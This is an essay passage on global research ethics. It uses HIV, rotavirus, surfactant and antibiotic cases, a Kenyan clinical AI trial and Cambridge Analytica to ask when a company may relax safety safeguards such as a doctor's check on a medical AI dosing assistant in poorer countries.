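
The global standard would block the company's use of the assistant, rather than its research, wherever no doctor is available to check it. People there would be worse off without the assistant only if it does more good than harm unchecked.

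### What the community could sustain

London defends the local de jure standard, which Steel calls the "appropriate local care" view. Under this standard, people in a trial may get less than the world's best care if they are not deprived of anything they *should* otherwise receive. London holds that everyone has a claim to the best protection their community's institutions can give while meeting the same claim from everyone else. Experts often disagree about what is best, so he requires care at least as good as an option that a reasonable minority of them would choose.

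This standard can lead to different answers in different poor countries. Steel thinks the 076 regimen was unlikely to qualify in most of them because of its cost. Thailand may have been an exception, as Studdert and Brennan suggested.

It is also more demanding for software than for drugs. Every course of zidovudine costs money to make, whereas a company that has already built a more accurate model can offer it in a second country for roughly the cost of running it. Because doctors are scarce there, the local standard might justify omitting the doctor's check, but it would rarely justify offering a worse model.

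The weak point is the word "attainable", because somebody has to decide what is. Steel collects several official answers:

- The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, looked to the standard that the country "endeavours to provide nationally". This respects the government's role, but a government that aims low also lowers what outsiders owe its people. Landes quotes a later Nuffield minimum, the best treatment available in the national public health system, which is close to the de facto standard again.
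- UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, in 2000 asked for the "highest level of care attainable in the host country". That is stricter, but it leaves open whose money counts. A doctor on the phone may be attainable if the company pays and unattainable if the clinic does.
- In 2021 UNAIDS referred instead to the package of HIV prevention methods that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. Neither a sponsor nor a government can bargain such a list down. An equivalent for AI advisers would be a published list of minimum safeguards, drawn up by people who do not sell them.

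Steel's own answer is a fair process in which a country sets its health priorities as it moves toward universal coverage. Through such a process, a country could weigh an hour a doctor spends checking an AI against an hour spent delivering babies. Few countries, rich or poor, had such a process in the 1990s. Where none exists, Steel would ask what a fair process might have decided. That question is reasonable, but it leaves a lot of room for judgment, so the company should not be the one to answer it.

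Marouf and Esplin propose a minimum standard for every country. Human rights law includes some duties that governments may not suspend even in an emergency, among them providing the drugs on WHO's essential medicines list. Marouf and Esplin want trial sponsors to give those drugs to control groups and to pay for them where they are not readily available. They also want a ban on placebos for treatable illnesses that can kill. One reason to set the same minimum everywhere is that sponsors can leave a country with stricter rules. Clinical trials in India fell by 93 percent after the government tightened its rules. Marouf and Esplin acknowledge that the list is incomplete because WHO adds a drug only after trials have shown that it works. The list contained no HIV drugs in the 1990s, so it alone would not have helped the women in the zidovudine trials.

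A more basic objection is that what a poor country can attain depends on its share of the world's resources, which may be unjust. London accepts this but thinks the standard should still depend on what the country can attain. If justice requires rich countries to transfer money to Uganda, more becomes attainable there and the local standard rises. This seems right as far as it goes, but it does little to help patients while the money isn't being transferred.

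Rid and Steel both treat the local de jure standard as a default. Rid would allow researchers to go below it when the risks are limited and the value of the research justifies them. Both also think that a sponsor who meets the standard still needs a positive reason for offering less than the best.

### How the official codes changed

The two main international codes have moved between these standards without clearly settling on one. The "best proven" promise that Angell cited entered the Declaration of Helsinki in 1975. In 1996 the World Medical Association added that placebos were still allowed where no proven method existed, but it did not say whether a method proven in America counted as proven in Côte d'Ivoire.

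In 2000, after the zidovudine dispute, the Association turned this promise to patients into a rule about trial design: researchers should test a new method against "the best current" ones. Within a year its council qualified the rule. The World Medical Association's *WMA Clarifies Its Ethical Guidance On The Use Of Placebo-Controlled Trials* announced that a placebo might be acceptable despite a proven therapy if there were compelling methodological reasons for using one, or if the condition was minor and the placebo added no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004) includes this as a note, which the general assembly added in 2002.

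Because the note joined its conditions with "or", a methodological reason alone could justify a placebo trial, and supporters of such trials usually had one. London writes that many critics saw the note as a free pass. Public Citizen blamed the note on pressure from the drug industry, the US Food and Drug Administration and the NIH. The Association's secretary general said it was meant to clear up problems of interpretation.

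In 2008 the Association replaced the "or" with an "and", as Marouf and Esplin's account shows. Since then, researchers have been allowed to withhold a proven treatment only if they have a compelling methodological reason and withholding it adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The 2013 revision kept both conditions, as does the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). The 2024 revision extends the rule to any treatment "other than" the best proven one, whereas the 2013 text covered only less effective treatments. It still does not define "best proven" as either the best in the world or the best available locally.

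A 2016 lecture at the NIH Clinical Center applied the stricter test to the zidovudine trials. Varying transmission rates arguably made a placebo necessary, but HIV infection is a serious harm, so the trials fail the test even though the proven regimen could not be used where they took place. The lecturer called this a dilemma, and London raises the same one against the global standard.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO set up, began nearer the global standard and allowed local exceptions. The 2002 edition of its *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research involving Human Subjects* ordinarily required comparison with the best treatment "available globally". According to Marouf and Esplin, the commentary gave sponsors some room to depart from this when developing a treatment for a country unlikely to get the established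 one. Since 2016 CIOMS has permitted researchers to withhold an established treatment only if they have compelling scientific reasons and this adds no more than a "minor increase above minimal risk". It calls placebos controversial when a country cannot afford the established treatment, and in such cases it requires the host country's ethics committee to seek expert advice and check what care participants will get afterwards. It also warns committees not to let people bear greater research risks merely because they are poor.

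Public Citizen objected that a draft of the CIOMS guidelines contradicted the Declaration of Helsinki, and predicted "document shopping", in which researchers choose a design first and then find a code that permits it. The prediction has held up fairly well. Marouf and Esplin note that the United States abandoned the Declaration in 2008 and still endorses guidance that is more permissive about placebos and was drafted partly by industry experts. An AI company can likewise decide what it wants to do and then pick a voluntary framework that permits it, so anyone judging its proposal should ask which standard it adopted before it knew the answer it wanted.

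### When is a difference a double standard?

If a company relaxes a safety requirement for poorer countries, it may be accused of having one rule for the rich and another for the poor. Macklin (2009), in *Maintaining ethical standards in research*, asks whether the hope of future benefits for poor countries can justify a lower standard there, and she defends a single standard for all. One reply, in *An Advocacy of a Modified Double Standard for Research in Developing Countries*, is that the very generous terms of a high standard may induce poor people to join studies they would otherwise refuse. This reply is weak when the generous term is medical care, which CIOMS says should not count as undue influence, whether given during or after a trial. A doctor's check on an AI's advice does not tempt anyone into danger either. London raises a stronger concern, that lavish care inside trials could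 draw staff and money away from everyone outside them.

Landes also rejects double standards, arguing that their defenders describe the context too narrowly. They consider a poor country's epidemic but leave out the lenders, the prices and the benefits that flow back to rich countries. For example, promising results from short nevirapine courses in poor countries led researchers to test adding the drug to the better regimens used in rich ones. WHO estimated that preventive care, meanwhile, reached between 1 and 35 percent of people in developing countries. These facts are good evidence of injustice but weaker evidence that the trials should have been designed differently, because giving every participant the 076 regimen would not have raised coverage after the trials ended.

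Wendler (2017), in *The Ethics of Research in Lower Income Countries*, argues that a double standard is wrong because it involves a kind of disrespect. He offers a three-step procedure for deciding whether a trial raises this concern, and finds that trials of treatments that fall short of the world's best rarely do. He thinks the harder question is when such a trial is a permissible and effective response to unequal access to care.

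If Wendler is right, we can't tell whether the company is disrespecting patients just by checking whether its requirements are the same in both countries. One way to look for disrespect is to ask what the company would do under similar conditions in the first country. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016) points out that low-resource settings also exist inside rich countries, so there will often be a real case to compare. Suppose a remote clinic in the first country loses its only doctor. If the company would switch the assistant off there but leave it on in the second country, it needs to explain why. A good explanation might be that patients in the first country can drive to a hospital. If the only explanation is that they can sue, the company is treating patients in the second country as mattering less.

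Some differences that look like double standards have an innocent explanation. *The ethics of using placebo in randomised controlled trials* defends a placebo group in a trial on relapsing malaria, partly because rich countries had no better cure either. Giving the antibiotic azithromycin to whole communities to reduce child deaths is a harder case. In interviews for *Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality*, experts discussed this as an "ethical double standard" because the practice would be unacceptable in rich countries. One bioethicist said nobody would recommend it in New York, mainly because alternatives are available there.

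That answer applies one principle to two sets of facts. The principle might be to treat a whole community when this prevents many deaths, the risk of drug resistance is tolerable and nothing better is available. Under that principle, mass treatment could be right in a place where child mortality is very high and wrong in New York. London's standard often gives grounds to criticise local practice, because it compares what people get with what their institutions could provide. A relativist could never criticise local practice, because they would say that each place's standard is right for that place. In the company's case, London's standard would require the doctor's check in any hospital in the second country that has enough doctors to do it, and could excuse the check only in clinics that have too few.

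### When the developer helps to set the local standard

The premise that nothing better is available is also the easiest to abuse, because the party invoking it may be responsible for the lack of better options. The public agencies that sponsored the zidovudine trials did not set the drug's price, though some critics thought that money and effort should go into lowering drug prices instead of testing weaker regimens. An AI developer, by contrast, usually sets the price of its system, chooses which languages to test it in, and then asks for relaxed safety requirements.

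Suppose the company sells its most accurate model at a price only rich hospitals can afford, offers the clinics an older one, and has tested the assistant in English but not in Hausa. It can truthfully say that a more accurate and properly tested assistant is not attainable in the clinics. If the local de jure standard is read carelessly, the company's own business decisions would have lowered its obligations.

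The comparison should count only the limits that the company could not remove at reasonable cost. A national shortage of doctors counts, but a price the company chose does not, unless the company can show that a lower price would not cover the cost of running the model. Missing language tests would rarely count. If a local clinician takes ten minutes to review each of the 6,000 cases needed to show a rate below one in 2,000, the review takes 1,000 hours. That is far more than a rural clinic could manage, but for the company it is roughly half a year of one person's salary.

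"Reasonable cost" still needs a limit, because a company that has to serve every clinic at a loss will leave, and patients may be worse off without it. But the threat to leave is also a bargaining tool, and the company knows its costs much better than a health ministry does. If the company says it cannot afford to do better in a particular setting, the ministry should ask to see the figures before it accepts the lower standard.

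## Weigh benefits and harms against what people have now

Suppose the figures confirm the company's claim that the clinics cannot sustain a doctor's check. The company must still show that patients do better with an unchecked assistant than without one. Its best argument is that the same product does more good where people are worse off, so a risk that is too high in the first country may be worth taking in the second. If that is right, insisting on the first country's requirement can lead to more deaths.

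A *baseline* is the situation with which an assessor compares a proposed deployment when counting its benefits and harms. For the average person,

net benefit = harm averted − harm caused = (b × e) − k

where b is the chance of harm at the baseline, e is the share of that harm the product prevents, and k is the chance that the product itself causes a harm of the same severity. If e and k were the same everywhere, a high enough b would always justify the product. In practice all three vary.

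### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly every young child. The first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, came into use in the United States in 1998. Within a year, officials had 15 reports of intussusception, a folding of the bowel into itself that can cause a fatal blockage. Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, put the risk at one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* cites a CDC range of one in 4,500 to one in 9,500. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in 1999.

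Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year and put about 55,000 in hospital, according to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011). In Africa and Asia it killed about 500,000 a year, by the figure that Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, use. Here is a rough version of the calculation for three countries, per million infants:

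| | United States | Venezuela | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 5–10 | 167 | 5,000 |
| Deaths averted by RotaShield | 4–8 | 83 | 2,500 |
| Deaths caused by bowel obstruction | up to 1 | 5 | 25 |

The table assumes 100 extra bowel obstructions per million infants in every country. It also assumes that the vaccine prevents 80 percent of rotavirus deaths in the United States and 50 percent elsewhere, and that an obstruction kills 1 percent of affected infants in the United States, 5 percent in Venezuela and 25 percent in India. The fatality rates follow *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (2012), in which Patel, Clark and colleagues deliberately set the rate for Africa and Asia high. A large study in nine African countries had found a rate of about 12 percent.

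Two of the three terms count against using the vaccine in India. An obstruction is far deadlier where few infants reach a surgeon in time, and rotavirus vaccines protect less well in poor countries. *The rotavirus story* (Smith, 2017) reports an efficacy of only about 42 percent for a later vaccine in Bangladesh. But a child in India was at least 500 times as likely to die of rotavirus as a child in the United States, and that difference outweighs both. The argument for relaxing a requirement works only if the baseline harm rises faster than the product's own harm. Whether it does for the dosing assistant is uncertain, because the lack of a doctor increases both harms.

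By this count, RotaShield would have prevented slightly more deaths than it caused even in the United States, along with thousands of hospital stays. Officials there gave it up partly to protect public confidence in vaccination as a whole, according to *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with former CDC officials and advisers. Parents who lose trust may refuse other vaccines too. That harm is real but hard to quantify, and it could spread to other countries.

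### The debate over using it elsewhere

The bioethicist Charles Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where one child in 200 died of rotavirus. Ugandan researchers had made much the same charge against critics of the zidovudine trials. Weijer estimated that the vaccine would, at worst, cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths from bowel obstruction, a small fraction of the deaths from rotavirus. The Venezuelan researcher Irene Pérez-Schael agreed that inaction also does harm, in a letter printed beside one by Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001) in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*. But she wanted a randomised trial first, because nobody knew how well the vaccine worked where mortality was high, or how common bowel obstruction was there.

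That trial never took place. Smith describes how the American researcher Roger Glass tried to persuade the Indian authorities to test RotaShield. They understood the numerical argument but thought it politically impossible to test a vaccine that the United States had abandoned, so a decision made for American infants in effect decided the matter for Indian infants too.

Bhan and Green think the withdrawal was prudent in the United States but that the failure to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. That figure is probably too high because it assumes that poor countries would have bought the vaccine quickly and given it to most of their children. Two safer vaccines were on the American market by 2008, and WHO recommended rotavirus vaccination worldwide in 2009, yet no low-income country had adopted either vaccine by July 2011. Price and funding were also obstacles.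 Still, preventing even a small fraction of 500,000 deaths a year would have saved many lives.

The newer vaccines also carried a small risk of bowel obstruction in several countries, with one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports no significant increase in seven African countries. As a precaution, WHO had advised in 2009 giving infants the first dose before 15 weeks of age, because natural bowel obstruction becomes much more common after three months. The limit excluded few American infants, since 93 percent of them got their first routine vaccines by then. In many poorer countries, roughly a fifth to a quarter of vaccinated children came in after the cutoff.

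Patel and colleagues estimated that dropping the age limit in low- and middle-income countries would prevent 47,200 more rotavirus deaths each year and cause 294 more deaths from bowel obstruction, or about one for every 160 prevented. In April 2012 WHO's advisers withdrew their recommendation that the limit apply everywhere and supported removing it where the benefits outweighed the risk.

This is a true relaxation, and it looks justified. Researchers published the numbers of deaths they expected it to prevent and cause, tested less favourable assumptions and left room for each country to decide. Clark, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, later redid the calculation for whole vaccination programmes without age limits. They found 369 deaths averted for each one caused. If few infants could reach a hospital in time,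 the lack of that safeguard cut the ratio by more than half, to 168, but the deaths averted still far outnumbered those caused.

### A positive balance is only a minimum

Bhan and Green ask how unsafe a vaccine could be before a poor country should refuse it. By the figures in the table, a vaccine for India would have to block the bowels of one infant in 100 before it killed as many children as it saved. Few people would want to use such a vaccine if a safer one were available. Bhan and Green therefore add a necessity condition, which requires that no other way of reaching the same goal would do less harm.

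The company should therefore compare the unchecked assistant with no assistant and with other versions the clinics could sustain. Suppose the unchecked version prevents 10 serious harms per 1,000 patients, and a version with a doctor on the phone for risky drugs prevents 14. The unchecked version is better than no assistant, but choosing it over the version with a doctor would leave four more serious harms per 1,000 patients. The company would need a good reason to do that, such as the phone service being too expensive to run.

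The formula also gives a death that the product causes the same weight as a death it fails to prevent. Many people think causing a death is worse. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite ethicists who argued after RotaShield that withholding a vaccine is just as culpable. The ethicists' argument is persuasive for a vaccine, because nobody knows in advance which infants will be harmed and vaccination improves the odds for each of them. It is less persuasive when a developer can predict who will be harmed.

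### Mass azithromycin and harms with no common unit

Programmes that give azithromycin to whole communities are harder to judge. In the MORDOR trial, children under five in three African countries received the antibiotic twice a year. Mortality fell overall, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of the three countries. Resistant bacteria became more common, and nobody has explained how the drug prevents the deaths. WHO recommends the practice in some places with very high child mortality.

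*Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality* draws on 35 interviews, about half of them with investigators who had worked on such trials. Some interviewees thought the programmes obligatory and others thought them impermissible. Both camps complained of a double standard. Critics said that rich countries would refuse the treatment for themselves, while supporters said that people in those countries demand antibiotics for every earache and then object to giving them to children in Niger.

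The experts were also unsure how to count the harm. One bioethicist asked what equation could weigh a 5 percent rise in resistance against a 2 percent fall in mortality. Resistance may harm people who never took the drug, some of them years later, whereas the deaths RotaShield caused and those it averted were all among infants in the same programme. Doubling or halving an uncertain figure didn't change the answer for the vaccine, but a different guess about future resistance could reverse it for azithromycin. Thoughtful people can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about the azithromycin programme.

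### Does AI deliver the benefit?

Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that in many poor countries the choice is between AI-assisted care and no care, so withholding medical AI will soon be indefensible. He relies mainly on studies of diagnostic accuracy. These provide some evidence about e, the share of harm that AI could prevent, but a correct diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it and the treatment is available.

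The best direct evidence comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan network where an earlier review of records found that clinicians had acted on much of the harmful advice and little of the good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial there that assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without GPT-4o. The model read the notes as the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and researchers phoned them after three and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan doctors, who did not know which patients' clinicians had the model, decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered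 harm such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77).

The likeliest reason why the two results point in opposite directions is that the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients were in the model's group and 24 in the other, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in the clinics where the model's group was larger, the raw totals make the model look worse than it is. These invented figures show the effect:

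| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 failed (3.0%) | 16 of 400 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 failed (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 failed (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 failed (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 failed (1.9%) |

The model cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the combined totals look better without it. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use, but it does not show an effect either. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 percent increase. The raw difference is about 0.15 percentage points, well within what chance would produce. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

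The best estimate of net benefit, as the formula defines it, is five failures prevented per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused. Agweyu and colleagues had optimistically planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. They call the assistance safe in their abstract, but the more reliable statement is their later concession that the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

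Other results were better. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the panel rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the model. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan rose by about 70 percent. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes more than better care. The trial found no difference in whether patients got the right antibiotics or antimalarials. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

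The red alerts suggest where the benefit may have been lost. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases, though some clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test. A newer model alone might not help much, since most of these alerts were already sound and clinicians usually didn't fully follow them.

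### "Better than nothing" is often a guess

The Kenyan patients already had a trained clinician in a well-run clinic, and only about 2 percent of treatments failed without the model, which left little to improve. Access to some care may be common elsewhere too. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For those people, the baseline is poor care, which an AI tool might improve or make worse.

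Supporters of relaxing the requirements can fairly reply that the benefit should be larger in worse clinics. If the model cut the odds of failure by the same 23 percent where one treatment in ten fails, it would prevent about 21 failures per 1,000 patients instead of five. But a clinic with no laboratory and few drugs may not be able to act on good advice, and its staff may be less able to spot bad advice, so we can't infer the net benefit there from the Nairobi trial.

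The company could at least measure how often patients get dangerous doses now. Its unchecked assistant suggests a dangerous dose to five patients in 1,000. If clinic staff would follow the assistant, and working alone they now give dangerous doses to 20 patients in 1,000, it would spare 15 of them. If staff now give dangerous doses to only 2.5 in 1,000, it would harm an extra 2.5. A review of 2,000 recent prescriptions would find about 40 dangerous doses in the first case and five in the second, so telling the cases apart would not take a large research project. The company would also have to count patients who now get no drug at all, because their illness may put them in great danger even though they face no risk from a wrong dose.

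### The tool may displace something better

A baseline taken from the present can also mislead because conditions change. Rotavirus deaths fell from about 450,000 in 2008 to about 200,000 in 2015, so an estimate based on 2008 deaths would have overstated the vaccine's later benefit. AI advice might also slow such progress. A ministry with an AI adviser in every clinic may feel less pressure to train clinical officers, and clinicians who rely on it may lose skills, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise.

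Some people interviewed about azithromycin had the same worry, that a "magic bullet" would draw donors away from clean water and community health work, which take longer and are harder to measure. Others called this a false choice. One investigator, speaking of mass treatment for a blinding eye infection, said it would be unfair to let people go blind during the 50 years that economic development might take. That is a good reply if the slower work keeps its money and staff, which an assessor can check. At four cents a patient, an AI adviser is unlikely to use up a clinic's budget. The greater danger is that a government will use it as an excuse to put off slower improvements.

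Strict requirements can sometimes push a service to improve. Patel and colleagues considered whether the age limit would encourage clinics and parents to vaccinate on time. They found no evidence that it would be enough, and children who came late would have gone unprotected. A company that must provide a doctor's check might find a cheap way to do it, or might not offer the service at all. Anyone who defends the requirement as an incentive should have some evidence that it works.

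### Averages can hide the people who are harmed

Suppose the dosing assistant cuts dangerous doses among adults from 10 to 4 per 1,000 but raises them among infants from 10 to 20. If nine in ten patients are adults, the overall rate falls from 10 to 5.6, which hides the increase among infants. Switching the assistant off for infants lowers the overall rate further, to 4.6, and leaves neither group worse off than it was without the assistant.

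In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend this kind of partial release. They compare three options when a system works badly for some groups: delay it for everyone, release it to everyone, or release it only to the groups for whom it works. Their easy case is a breast cancer tool that Cambridge researchers built on data from nearly a million women and did not offer to men. Men lost nothing, and delaying the tool would have hurt many women. Their hard case is Google's skin-disease app. Its model's training data included 46 images of the darkest skin type out of 16,530, and the data used to check the model included one out of 4,146.

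If such an app did dark-skinned patients more harm than good, Vandersluis and Savulescu would consider offering it only to light-skinned patients, provided that the developer is open about the gap, the excluded patients get extra services, and work to collect the missing data starts urgently. If the app helped dark-skinned patients overall but was less reliable for them, they would release it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group. *Generalization*, an article on clinical AI, warns that groups go missing from training data because of past neglect, and that leaving them out again repeats that neglect.

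Selective deployment seems the right default when a developer knows which patients it would harm, provided the excluded patients have another source of care. Under these proposals, they can see a human professional instead, but a clinic without doctors may have no one to send them to. If the company has not tested its assistant in Hausa, it can release only the English version. Hausa speakers would be no better or worse off than before, but if most of them are poorer than the English speakers, the gap between the two groups would widen. That is a strong reason to test in Hausa soon, but it does little to justify keeping the assistant from everyone.

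### Waiting for local evidence also has a cost

The harm from each month without a useful product is the net benefit per person multiplied by the number of people who would have used it. That harm is severe for a vaccine that prevents one death in every 400 infants, as the table implies for India. It was much smaller for the Kenyan model. If the model truly prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, it would have prevented about 23 in the trial's comparison group, and most failures in the trial did not involve death or a hospital stay.

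Local evidence can also be gathered faster than those who would skip it assume. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, and clinicians who already had the model treated half of them. A company that cannot reach every clinic at once could choose the first ones at random and compare them with those still waiting. This would not delay any patient's access to the assistant, and the company would learn whether an unchecked assistant does more good than harm.

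## Find out why the requirement is being lowered

Even if a careful rollout shows that patients do better with the unchecked assistant than without it, the company should have to say why it dropped the doctor's check, because its reason is a good guide to what it will do later. A company that dropped the check for lack of doctors should restore it once doctors are available, but one that dropped it because nobody would object probably won't.

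Research ethicists ask something similar of trial sponsors. *Responsiveness* requires research or deployment in a poor community to address that community's own needs. On what Steel calls the "responsiveness" view, a sponsor may give participants less than the world's best care only if the research meets local health needs, the lower standard is scientifically necessary, and the trial does not undercut the care people there already get. An AI adviser would undercut that care if, for example, a district dismissed its clinical officers once the software arrived.

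The zidovudine trials addressed a local need, since health ministries wanted a regimen they could afford. It is more doubtful that the trials needed a placebo, because the Harvard team in Thailand ran its trial without one.

### Can a second-best treatment meet a need?

Some critics thought the zidovudine trials did not even respond to poor countries' needs. As Steel presents the objection, Lurie and Wolfe held that research does not respond to a poor country's needs if it develops a treatment that researchers expect to be worse than the best existing one. They thought researchers should look for cheap treatments that work equally well. The bioethicist Udo Schüklenk went further and wanted the effort to go into lowering drug prices, building up health services and finding fairer ways to reward innovation.

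Steel replies that an equally good cheap treatment may not exist, and that the trials needed to find one can be too large to run. Work on prices and health services may take many years to produce results, and it can go on alongside research into second-best treatments. The price of HIV drugs did fall steeply in the early 2000s, so Schüklenk's approach had some chance of working, but the fall came too late for women who were pregnant in 1996.

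Steel's reply does not help a sponsor whose own prices put the best treatment out of reach.

### Whose need, and who gets the product afterwards?

London's *Responsiveness to Host Community Health Needs* distinguishes two meanings of "local need." On the strict reading, research must address a health problem that is a priority for the community. On the permissive reading, research may address any health problem that some people there have, provided it serves the community's other priorities, for example by training staff. Prostate cancer exists in countries where malaria and HIV kill far more people at younger ages. A prostate cancer trial there would pass the permissive test but probably fail the strict one.

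The 2002 CIOMS guidelines contain wording that supports each reading. The Nuffield Council chose the permissive one, arguing that even research on a low-priority problem builds local skills. That is a real benefit, but the sponsors of almost any foreign project can claim it, so the permissive reading excludes very little.

A related demand is that the product be *reasonably available* to the community after the trial. Without it, researchers could study a local disease and never help anyone who has it. In 1993 CIOMS asked sponsors to agree before a trial began to make any successful product reasonably available to people in the host country, and to justify exceptions. Public Citizen's *Letter Regarding Challenges Conducting Research in Developing Countries* attacked a draft from a US advisory commission for letting trials proceed even if the community would never get the treatment.

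For an AI pilot, "available" needs to be defined specifically, because a vendor can withdraw software overnight. Before the pilot starts, the clinics should know what the assistant will cost afterwards, which languages it will work in and how long the company will support it. They should also ask who benefits from their corrections. If clinic staff spend a year correcting the assistant's mistakes and the company then sells the improved version only to rich hospitals, the pilot did not respond to the clinics' needs, whatever disease it addressed.

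### Surfaxin

Very premature babies often lack surfactant, a substance the lungs need to take in oxygen. By 2001, doctors in rich countries commonly used about half a dozen replacement surfactants to save them. That year the American company Discovery Laboratories proposed to test a new one, Surfaxin, in poor Latin American communities whose hospitals had no surfactants. As London describes the plan, the company would modernise the hospitals' intensive care units, then give half the babies Surfaxin and the other half, about 325 dangerously ill newborns, a placebo.

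| | Short-course zidovudine | Surfaxin |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Countries that could not afford the 076 regimen | Mainly rich countries, which already had surfactants |
| What a placebo comparison could show | Whether the short course was better than nothing, which health ministries wanted to know | Whether Surfaxin was better than nothing, which doctors with other surfactants did not need to know |
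| Supply after the trial | Sponsors hoped governments would adopt it, but South Africa was slow to fund it | No agreement to supply the host communities |

Critics argued that the trial served the company's profits, since Surfaxin was no better suited to poor hospitals than existing surfactants. They also objected that the host communities had no assurance of getting the drug, and that the placebo group was a double standard because the United States would not have allowed one.

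Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defended the plan. Half the babies would get a surfactant and better intensive care, and the other half would get only the better intensive care, so "all the people in the trial would have been better off". If the company had to compare Surfaxin with an existing drug, it might move the trial to a rich country, and the Latin American babies would get nothing.

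Temple was probably right that the babies would have done better in the trial than without it. But that justifies a placebo only if the alternative was no trial. Discovery could have given the second group an existing surfactant, and those babies would then have been better off still. The obstacle was that this trial would take longer and cost more. In a study published in 2005, the company did compare Surfaxin with existing surfactants, so the placebo was not indispensable. (Whether a deal that benefits everyone can nevertheless be unfair is a separate question.)

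The dosing company could repeat Temple's defence almost word for word, saying that every clinic gets an assistant it did not have and that the company may leave if the ministry insists on a doctor's check. The ministry should then ask what, apart from the company's costs, prevents the check.

### Three reasons for a weaker requirement

A company might give any of three reasons for dropping a safeguard.

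**Nobody there can supply what the requirement calls for.** This is the best reason for lowering a requirement, and an outsider can test it. The company should be able to show that it looked for doctors, including doctors in other cities who could work by phone, and say what it offered to pay them. If it found none, it may drop the doctors' check until doctors become available, but not the other safeguards that are still possible.

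**The requirement does more harm than good.** WHO's age limit for rotavirus vaccination led to far more deaths than it prevented. In the dosing assistant's case, 50 of every 10,000 suggestions are dangerous, and a doctor checking them all would stop 45. If each check costs a dollar, the clinics pay $10,000, or about $220 for each dangerous dose stopped. A poor health service might prevent more harm by spending that money on oxygen or nurses. But this justifies dropping the check only if the money is spent that way, or if a lower price lets the assistant reach more patients. If the company keeps the $10,000, patients lose a protection and get nothing in return.

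**Nobody enforces it.** A lack of enforcement lets a company drop a safeguard but doesn't justify dropping it. Companies will rarely admit that this is their reason, so an assessor has to infer it. One way is to imagine that the second country passes a law next month requiring the check. If the company could comply within weeks and still make money, it could already afford the check.

Motives are usually mixed, and a ministry should not refuse a helpful product just because the seller is greedy. It should ask whether one of the first two reasons would justify the lower requirement without the third.

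### Cambridge Analytica and ethics dumping

*Ethics dumping* means moving practices that people would refuse at home to places with weaker protection. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) gives Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, as a clear example. The firm used Nigeria's 2015 and Kenya's 2017 elections to test and develop its algorithmic tools for influencing voters. According to the paper, the firm chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's, and intended to use the tools later in American and British votes.

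The timing fits Nigeria better than Kenya. The Kenyan work came after the 2016 American presidential election and British referendum on EU membership, so it cannot have been a rehearsal for either. It could still have been ethics dumping, since a firm can exploit weak laws for a paying client without planning to use the product at home.

Neither of the respectable reasons for lowering the requirement applies here. Asking people before using their data doesn't require scarce specialists, and it is hard to see what larger benefit Nigerian or Kenyan voters got from not being asked. The remaining reason is the lack of enforcement. The work also didn't meet any need the voters had, and Mohamed and colleagues report that the tools interfered with the elections and worked against social cohesion.

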